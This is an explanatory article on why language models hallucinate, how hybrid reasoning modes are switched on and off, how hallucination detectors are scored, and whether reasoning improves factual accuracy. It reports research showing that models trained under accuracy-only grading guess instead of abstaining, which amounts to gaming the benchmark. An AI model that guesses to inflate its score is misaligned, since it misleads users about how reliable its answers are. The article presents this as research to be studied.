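# Switchable reasoning modes and automated hallucination detectors: how they work and how reliable they are

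## What do hallucination, reasoning mode and hallucination detector mean?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their writing is fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in the source the model had to follow. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it implies that the program has a mind, but it remains in common use.

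Developers offer two kinds of tool against hallucinations. A reasoning mode makes the model write out its working before answering. A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely an answer, or part of one, is to be a hallucination.

### Why fluent text can be false

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) and so on. No step in this process looks up facts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model until its probabilities resemble those of human writing, which is not labeled as true or false.

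After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is by far the most likely continuation, so the model produces one even if the right date never appeared in its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

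Their explanation begins with a theorem about pretraining. Take all the plausible texts a model might produce and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Mix valid training text half and half with errors picked at random, then use the model to sort the mixture: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share that lands on the wrong side. The rate err at which the same model generates errors then satisfies

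err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. The term δ is the difference between how often the model's own output exceeds the 1/|E| threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score simply by rescaling its probabilities. When both terms are small, a model must generate errors at about twice the rate at which it confuses valid text with invalid text, even if its training data contained no mistakes.

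The theorem also predicts which errors to expect. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares predicting them to sorting pet photographs by the pet's birthday, at which any algorithm would fail. For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so models seldom get them wrong.

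Invented book and article references, a well-known kind of hallucination, don't fit this rule well. They are common, even though real publications are usually mentioned in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that these errors occur instead because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

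### Why further training has not removed the problem

The theorem's lower bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining and does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and developers train their models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that remain after this training on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting not to know, scores the same as an error, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide may still place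 an honest "I don't know" below a helpful answer with factual errors.

Penalizing wrong answers can have a large effect on a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores much higher if each wrong answer loses a point. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure from leaderboards.

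More direct evidence comes from experiments that change the reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions from the dataset NaturalQuestions. Before this training, and with an instruction to abstain when uncertain, the model answered 38.7% correctly and 55.3% wrongly. When training gave one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the model never abstained, and it answered 56.3% correctly and 43.7% wrongly. When training also took off a point for each wrong answer, abstention rose to 53.6% and wrong answers fell to 11.5%, as the incentive account predicts, at least for a small model. But correct answers also fell, to 34.9%, because the model now abstained on many questions it could have got right. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward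 for abstaining can cut wrong answers without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their penalties in the question itself. For example, a right answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" could earn 0, and an error could lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

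They also showed how scoring models only on accuracy discourages developers from using a safeguard. In February 2026 they had four commercial models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro's dropping from 0.71 to 0.61. When they deducted one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52.

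### Factual errors and unfaithful answers

The wrong birthday is a factual error, a false statement about the world. An answer is unfaithful if the supplied source does not support it, even if it is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that writes that water is odorless in its summary of this passage has hallucinated, even though the statement is true, because its task was to follow the passage.

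Names for the two kinds of hallucination vary. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls them "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations. *HalluLens* (2025) uses "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", and treats factuality as a separate problem. It judges extrinsic hallucinations against the training data, which may itself be out of date or wrong.

A detector that compares the answer with the passage would catch the claim that water is odorless. One that compares it with an encyclopedia would miss it, and one that looks for signs of uncertainty in the model might too, since a model can be certain that water is odorless. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three small open models. On short factual questions with no source, most of the measures separated wrong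 answers from right ones moderately or strongly. On answers that human annotators had checked against a supplied text, they performed much closer to chance, and the best measures on one dataset were often not the best on another. The models date from 2023 and are weak by today's standards, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a model of any size can be certain of a claim that the supplied text does not support.

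### Reasoning on, reasoning off

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a question before its final answer. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told to give only the number, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, went through the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. Kalai and colleagues, who report both results, point out that the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. Spelling the word out in the trace separates the letters so the model can count them.

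V3 and R1 are separate models, whereas a hybrid model is one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that can answer with or without reasoning. It writes a trace before the answer only when reasoning is on. Some models also have a graded setting called reasoning effort, which runs from none to maximum and controls how much the model reasons.

The model generates its reasoning trace token by token, like any other text, so the trace can contain false statements. It also can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. o4-mini is a reasoning model, yet it answered three-quarters of SimpleQA questions incorrectly.

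### Scores, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

A detector computes a score and raises a flag when the score is above a threshold. The score may come from comparing the answer with a source, from checking whether repeated answers agree, or from a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to produce each token).

Suppose a detector gives each of ten answers a score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.65, and a person then checks each answer. The numbers are invented.

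| Answer | Score | What the check finds | Flag at 0.65? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Hallucination | Yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | Hallucination | Yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | Sound | Yes |
| 4 | 0.71 | Hallucination | Yes |
| 5 | 0.62 | Sound | No |
| 6 | 0.55 | Sound | No |
| 7 | 0.40 | Hallucination | No |
| 8 | 0.30 | Sound | No |
| 9 | 0.20 | Sound | No |
| 10 | 0.10 | Sound | No |

Four of the ten answers are hallucinations, and the detector flags three of them. Its recall, the share of hallucinations that it flags, is 3 in 4, or 75%. Some papers call this the true positive rate. The detector also flags answer 3, which is sound, so its false positive rate, the share of sound answers that it flags, is 1 in 6, or 17%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 3 in 4, or 75%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all answers that are hallucinations, and it drops when hallucinations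 are rarer than the four in ten assumed here.

Moving the threshold changes all of these figures while the scores stay the same.

| Threshold | Flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.35 | 7 | 100% | 50% | 57% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags only hallucinations but misses half of them. At 0.35, it catches all four but also flags half of the sound answers. No threshold catches all four without flagging some sound answers, because answer 7, a hallucination, scores lower than three sound answers. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Someone checking elevator limits would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a hallucination.

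Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random sound answer. Four hallucinations and six sound answers make 24 pairs. Of the hallucinations, answers 1 and 2 outscore all six sound answers, answer 4 outscores five and answer 7 outscores three, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Using a detector in practice still requires a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the chosen threshold.

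Switching reasoning on changes how the model produces an answer. This may improve the answer, but the user still gets no indication of whether it is right. A detector checks an answer that is finished or still being written, without changing it. If the detector flags a problem, something else has to act on the flag. The system can withhold the answer, look for a source, pass the case to a person, or run the question again with reasoning on.

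## How is reasoning switched on and off?

In a hybrid model, a small piece of text in the prompt switches reasoning on or off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two modes as the same model given two different prompts. The best-documented case is Qwen3, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025.

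### What the model receives

Chat software puts the user's question into a template before passing it to the model. The template adds markers for the start and end of the user's message and for the start of the reply, and the model continues the text from there. Qwen3 also has markers for the start and end of a reasoning trace. Its prompts with reasoning on and off are identical until the reply begins.

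| Order | Prompt with reasoning on | Prompt with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker for the start of the user's message | Marker for the start of the user's message |
| 2 | The question | The question |
| 3 | Marker for the end of the user's message | Marker for the end of the user's message |
| 4 | Marker for the start of the reply | Marker for the start of the reply |
| 5 | | Marker for the start of a trace |
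| 6 | | Marker for the end of a trace |
| What the model then writes | A start marker, the trace, an end marker and the answer | The answer |

A developer turns reasoning off by setting the template option enable_thinking to false. The software then writes an empty reasoning trace at the start of the reply, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) shows. In the model's training examples, a closed trace always came just before an answer, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

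Qwen3 has a second control, which users can operate by typing `/think` or `/no_think`. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this flag can go in the user's message or in the developer's standing instructions, and if a conversation contains several flags, the model follows the latest one. With `/no_think` alone, the model has to write the empty trace itself, as it learned to do in training. The template option is firmer because it puts the empty trace in the prompt.

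Some reasoning models have no trained off switch, and their template ends with the marker that starts a reasoning trace. Researchers can still make such a model skip its reasoning by faking a finished trace. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) does this with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", followed by the end marker.

An empty trace works best in the exact prompt format the developer used in training. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that also accept images and video, compared the official off setting with the reasoning-on prompt followed by an empty trace. For the Qwen3.5 models, the two prompts are the same. Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 have an extra line or flag in the reasoning-on prompt, and adding an empty trace after it made these models 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the official off setting. This is probably because the prompt then combines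 a request for reasoning with a trace showing that none took place.

### How one model learns both modes

Alibaba's team trained the largest Qwen3 models to reason first and to answer directly afterwards, in four stages.

The first stage gave the model a small set of worked examples. The team gathered problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with checkable answers, and dropped those that an older model could solve without reasoning. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. The team removed solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork. They kept this stage short to avoid limiting what the model could learn in the next one.

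The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker grades the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage used only 3,995 problems. In 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

The third stage, which the team calls thinking mode fusion, trained the model to answer directly as well. The team fine-tuned it on a mix of examples with full reasoning traces and examples with empty ones. The second-stage model wrote the full traces itself, so that the new training would not weaken its reasoning. The examples with empty traces carried the no-reasoning flag and covered a wider range of tasks, from coding and mathematics to translation, creative writing and role play. Some reasoning examples had no flag, which made reasoning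 the default.

In the fourth stage, the team applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, rewarding the model for, among other things, obeying the flags and placing the markers correctly.

The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones instead of going through these stages. They were first trained on the larger models' answers in each mode. They then generated their own answers, while training moved their token probabilities towards those of a larger model. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process.

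### Budgets and effort levels

A token budget is a maximum length for the trace. When a Qwen3 trace reaches the limit, the software interrupts it and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the solution must come now, followed by the end marker. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. Alibaba's team did not train Qwen3 to do this, but found that a model trained on both full and empty traces could also answer from an incomplete one.

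Budgets also stop traces that would otherwise never end. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that, on some questions, the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never wrote the end marker and kept reasoning until they ran out of room. Without a limit they scored close to zero on benchmarks, so the evaluation capped every trace at 32,000 tokens.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes reasoning effort as guidance to the model. A low setting encourages the model to finish early, but doesn't cut off unfinished reasoning as a budget does. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effort setting is a line added to the prompt.

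A reasoning trace that the software cuts short can raise the success rate without reducing the number of wrong actions. *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperation test built around a bomb puzzle, ran Qwen-3.8-Flash 216 times at each of three settings. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of runs with reasoning off, 30.6% with a budget of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Compared with reasoning off, the budget reduced timeouts from 75 runs to 41, but runs that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109.

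### Reasoning that leaks into direct answers

An empty trace doesn't stop the model from reasoning in its answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by running Qwen3-8B in both modes on AIME24, MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For comparison, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no reasoning mode.

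| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63%, 11,394 tokens | 24%, 4,062 tokens | 7%, 1,729 tokens |
| MATH500 | 93%, 4,384 tokens | 83%, 958 tokens | 60%, 703 tokens |
| GPQA | 59%, 7,451 tokens | 48%, 1,365 tokens | 30%, 775 tokens |

*Accuracy and average output length.*

Turning reasoning off shortened Qwen3-8B's output by 64% to 82%, but its direct answers were still longer than the older model's. They also contained words typical of a reasoning trace, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which the older model never used. On AIME24, Qwen3-8B wrote such words 184 times with reasoning off and 12,184 times with it on. In one geometry problem with reasoning off, it left the trace empty but worked through the steps in its answer, said partway through that something was not correct, and gave the wrong answer,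 51. With reasoning on, it reached the right answer, 113.

Wang and colleagues then had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether the answers contained real reasoning. It found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the supposedly direct answers across three sizes of Qwen3 and all three benchmarks.

These figures probably overstate how badly the switch fails. The AIME24 prompt printed in the paper asks the model to reason step by step, so a model that shows its working there is following instructions. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also differ in ways other than the reasoning mode, which could explain part of the difference in length.

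Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training three models from the same starting point: one only on reasoning examples, one only on direct examples and a hybrid on both. On MATH500 with reasoning on, the hybrid was about as good as the reasoning-only model (86% against 87%). With reasoning off, it wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, against 430 for the direct-only model, and used "wait" and similar words 64,622 times, while the direct-only model never used them. Reasoning that leaks into direct answers is a fault for someone who turned it off to save time or money, but it also made the hybrid more accurate than the direct-only model (77% against 53%).

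Wang and colleagues identified four changes in training that make direct answers shorter. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 with reasoning off.

| Change in training | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60% → 64% |
| Different questions for the two modes, instead of the same ones (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62% → 62% |
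| Twice as many direct examples as reasoning examples, instead of roughly equal numbers (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63% → 67% |
| Reasoning examples first and then both kinds, instead of both from the start (20,000 examples) | 2,214 → 870 | 60% → 47% |

Training on reasoning first, however, lowered accuracy by 13 points with 20,000 examples, although the loss almost vanished with 140,000. Using different questions for the two modes made little difference when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that training on both kinds of example from the start works poorly because the reasoning examples dominate the learning, but they have not tested this directly.

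The final recipe used 140,000 examples and trained on reasoning first. It used the same questions for both modes because using different ones would have left less data. Compared with training on a single mixture of 80,000 examples, the recipe cut direct answers on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reduced occurrences of "wait" and similar words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy on MATH500 held steady in both modes. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics exam questions, direct answers also became about half as long, but their accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. Much of the earlier accuracy apparently depended on the leaked reasoning.

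*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by some of the same researchers, instead tries to fix the leak by changing the network's design. The token that selects the mode also selects a route through the network, which stays fixed for the whole answer.

Larger and newer models also write out reasoning when their reasoning mode is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, with reasoning turned off, or set to "minimal" for Gemini. They had GPT-5.5 check whether the text before the final answer contained at least one step of inference. Five human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction to answer without any reasoning.

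| Type of question | Answers with visible reasoning, reasoning off | The same, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

The instruction also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points in the five models that can turn reasoning off completely. Lei and colleagues tried a harsher method on four models, beginning the reply with "The answer is" and letting the model fill in the rest. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%, counting only the first answer given.

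The open-ended questions were all mathematics, so the table mixes the effect of the answer format with that of the subject. To separate them, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same numerical questions in all three formats. Visible reasoning appeared in 37% of yes-or-no answers, 87% of multiple-choice answers and 90% of open-ended answers. Giving the model a proposed answer to check therefore makes visible reasoning much less common, but most of the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended questions in the table seems to come from the mathematics.

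"Reasoning off" is therefore best understood to mean that the model writes no separate reasoning trace. Experiments that compare the two modes on mathematics often compare long working with short working. Tests on the yes-or-no questions, most of which ask about facts, come much closer to comparing reasoning with no reasoning.

### One model or two

In the Qwen3 report, Alibaba's team argued that a hybrid model is cheaper and simpler to run than two separate models, and that it lets developers control how much it reasons. But in July 2025, three months after the release, the team announced on X that it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode", VentureBeat reported. It would instead train separate models for direct answers and for reasoning, to get the best quality from each. Qwen says the reasoning version of its largest model supports only reasoning and needs no switch.

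Junyang Lin, who formerly led the Qwen team, wrote in a March 2026 essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, that the hard part of merging the two modes was the training data, because the modes require opposite behavior. Direct answers should be short, fast and correctly formatted, while reasoning should use extra tokens to explore alternatives. Unless the data is carefully selected, Lin wrote, a merged model becomes mediocre at both, with bloated reasoning and less reliable direct answers. Many business customers also wanted a cheap, fast model for bulk work such as labeling and rewriting, and had little use for a reasoning mode.

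Wang and colleagues' experiments support only half of this account. Hybrid training barely affected the reasoning mode, while direct answers became much longer. Their models were small and trained mostly on mathematics, so a commercial model trained on more varied data might behave differently.

Other developers moved towards hybrids during the same period. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single model with optional reasoning because it believed reasoning should be part of a model rather than a separate product. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 also combined the two modes. Lin thinks a merged model is worthwhile if it offers a smooth range of effort and, ideally, picks the right amount by itself. Alibaba has since returned to hybrids with the Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-27B, which can all run with reasoning on or off.

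### Controls in current products

OpenAI's effort scale has grown over time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* notes that earlier reasoning models such as o3 had only "low", "medium" and "high". GPT-5.2 went down to "none", its default, and added "xhigh" above "high". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists six levels for GPT-6.1 Terra, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also accept "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra do not, and OpenAI advises developers to use "low" instead. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a third-party listing, gives the same restriction for that model, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Developers can also change the effort partway through a conversation, for example by raising it for a hard step and lowering it for routine follow-ups.

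Anthropic's Claude has a single effort setting that affects reasoning, answer length and tool use, according to *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)* (2026), a June post on a personal blog. OpenAI has a separate setting for answer length. Google's Gemini models popularized the adjustable token budget. Gemini-3-Flash now has named levels, and the lowest that Lei and colleagues could select was "minimal".

Controls vary widely among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to documentation from Tinfoil, a company that hosts such models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason and use maximum effort unless set otherwise. The enable_thinking option that works on Qwen3 has no effect on GLM-5.3. A developer who relies on that option to turn reasoning off and switches to GLM-5.3 would still get, and pay for, a full reasoning trace.

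| Model | Control | Can reasoning be off? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Yes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No | OpenAI |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Levels from minimal to high | No | Lei and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off or high, as tested | Yes | Lei and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Switch, plus an effort line in the prompt | Yes | *S1Arena-MM* |
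| Gemma 4 | Switch | Yes | *S1Arena-MM* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effort level, max by default | No | Tinfoil |
| GLM-5.3 | Effort level, max by default | No | Tinfoil |
| gpt-oss | low, medium, high | No | Tinfoil |

Users of several of the most capable models can no longer turn reasoning off and can only choose how much the model reasons. To test how reasoning affects these models, researchers have to compare low reasoning effort with high.

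The setting can also limit which detectors a developer can use. OpenAI's GPT-6 models return token probabilities only when effort is set to none. Some detectors need those probabilities, so they cannot work on GPT-6 Astra, where effort can't be set to none.

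## Does switching reasoning on make answers more accurate?

Switching reasoning on can double a model's score in competition mathematics. On questions that ask for a single fact, it usually adds a few percentage points at most, and it turns some right answers into wrong ones. The clearest evidence comes from hybrid models, because researchers can test the same weights on the same questions in both modes.

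### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran five sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. (They are a different team from the one that measured how reasoning leaks into direct answers.) The models had to answer questions in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, from memory. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded each answer against the known right answer.

| Model | Wrong in both modes | Repaired by reasoning | Spoiled by reasoning | Right in both modes | Accuracy, off → on |
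|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.98% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 19.32% | 24.7% → 31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.06% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 33.96% | 39.8% → 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.08% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 44.68% | 52.2% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.43% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 52.36% | 59.1% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.60% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 54.92% | 61.2% → 65.1% |

Out of 1,000 questions, reasoning corrected about 117 of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but made 75 of its right answers wrong, a net gain of 42. Those 75 were about one in seven of the answers it had got right without reasoning. The share was one in ten for the largest model and more than one in five for the smallest.

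On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, gains and losses nearly canceled out. Reasoning corrected 9.42% of Qwen3-8B's answers and changed 8.12% from right to wrong. Results were similar for the 14B and 32B models, so using a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues call a spoiled answer a "thinking-induced hallucination", which is a little too strong. The judge graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers counted the last two as wrong. If reasoning changed a model's answer from the right one to "I don't know", it appears in the table as a spoiled answer, although the model has not hallucinated.

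Chance also explains some of the changes, since a model can give different answers to the same question even in the same mode. To prepare training data, the researchers collected six answers in each mode to each of 76,523 other TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-8B, they kept the questions on which the direct answers were right at least three more times than the reasoned ones, or the reasoned answers at least five more times than the direct ones. Only 5,721 questions (7.5%) qualified, whereas 19.2% of answers in the single-answer test changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The selection rule was strict, so 7.5% is probably too low an estimate of how often the mode matters. But many of the changes in the table must have come from questions on which the model's answers varied even within the same mode.

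### Why extra steps help with mathematics more than with recall

The same models gained far more in mathematics than on factual questions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three American mathematics competitions (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25) rose from 39.0% to 79.2% when reasoning was switched on. Its average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 25.7% to 27.6%.

A reasoning trace can help with a mathematics problem because the question normally contains all the information needed, and the trace breaks the solution into steps that are each easy to predict. The model can also check a step, for example by substituting a result into the original equation.

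A factual question usually doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. Nobody can work out which country administers Christmas Island from its name, so the model needs to have learned that fact already. A trace can still help if the model learned the fact but doesn't produce it immediately. Writing down related facts may make the right name a more likely continuation, and listing several candidates lets the model compare them. This is presumably how reasoning corrected some of the trivia answers. But the trace adds no outside evidence, and a false statement in it can influence the answer just as a true one can.

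In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model correctly answered "Australia" to a question about Christmas Island with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Many other reasoning traces that turned a right answer into a wrong one contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused". A second thought can help in mathematics by leading the model to recheck a calculation, but when the model is recalling a fact, it often has nothing to check the second thought against and may replace a good first guess with a worse one.

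If this account is right, reasoning should help least when the model never learned the fact, and the results are consistent with this. On SimpleQA, whose questions are obscure, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 4.2% to 5.0%. On HotpotQA, where a question requires linking two or more facts, it rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. This gain is larger but still much smaller than the one in mathematics, because the model has to recall each fact before it can link them.

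Reasoning also uses more tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,090 tokens per TriviaQA question, although the answer is often just a name.

### Using direct answers to train better reasoning

If a model often has the right answer before it begins to reason, its direct answers can serve as a reference in training. Wang and colleagues used this idea in MARGO, a training method that modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

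GRPO normally compares reasoned answers only with other reasoned answers. MARGO instead puts six reasoned answers and two direct ones in each group. A right answer earns 1 and any other answer loses 1. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting and a step that rescales the rewards, the advantage of a reasoned answer is

A = (R − μ_on) + (1 − α) × (μ_on − μ_off)

Here R is the answer's reward, μ_on and μ_off are the average rewards with reasoning on and off, and α, the share of reasoned answers in the group, is 0.75. The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The second term lowers the advantage of every reasoned answer if direct answers do better on that question, and raises it if direct answers do worse.

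Suppose two of the six reasoned answers are right, so their average reward is −0.33. Ordinary GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of 1.33 and the wrong ones −0.67. If both direct answers are right, MARGO changes these advantages to 1 and −1, so training more strongly discourages the wrong reasoning. If both direct answers are wrong, the advantages become 1.5 and −0.5, so training more strongly reinforces the reasoning that found the right answer.

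The table gives average accuracy on the six sets of factual questions.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, after ordinary GRPO | Reasoning on, after MARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3% | 22.8% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.9% | 29.6% |

MARGO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy about as much as switching reasoning on had. With MARGO, reasoning also turned fewer of Qwen3-4B's right answers into wrong ones on all three datasets where individual answers were tracked. Qwen3-8B's average on mathematics rose from 79.2% to 80.7%. Its reasoning traces on factual questions were, if anything, slightly longer than before, so its improvement on those questions didn't come from reasoning less.

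Part of MARGO's lead over ordinary GRPO may come from the choice of training questions. Both methods used only training questions where the two modes clearly differed. On such questions, the reasoned answers tend to be all correct or all wrong. Ordinary GRPO then has little to learn from a group made up only of reasoned answers, because their rewards are almost equal. Qwen3-4B trained with MARGO on the same number of randomly chosen questions averaged 22.9% accuracy, practically the same as without any training.

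It is also uncertain whether MARGO reduces hallucinations. Its reward scores "I don't know" as low as a false answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading leads models to guess. The published results give only the share of right answers, so some of the gain may come from more guessing.

### Reading, remembering and predicting

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read a description, keep track of changes and predict what will happen next. It uses three settings: a grid of rooms, chess and the Linux command line. Software tracks the complete state of each grid or chessboard, so it can grade the answers without human judges. The grid part has 33 levels and 839 questions. In it, the model reads a text description of what a character has observed, then answers questions such as whether an object is present, where it is or what an action will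 cause.

The table gives the share of wrong answers on the grid test for two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning off and with reasoning on at medium effort.

| What the question tests | Sonnet 4.6, off → on | Opus 4.6, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: reading details from the current description | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Memory: tracking objects over several observations | 5.0% → 6.2% | 3.8% → 3.8% |
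| Cause and effect: predicting the result of an action or event | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Uncertainty: recognizing when there is too little evidence | 1.1% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| Compound: combining information from several places | 7.6% → 7.5% | 4.6% → 4.7% |
| All questions | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% |

Reasoning more than halved the perception errors. This is probably because the information is in the prompt and a reasoning trace lets the model go through it item by item, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it counted the letters in a word.

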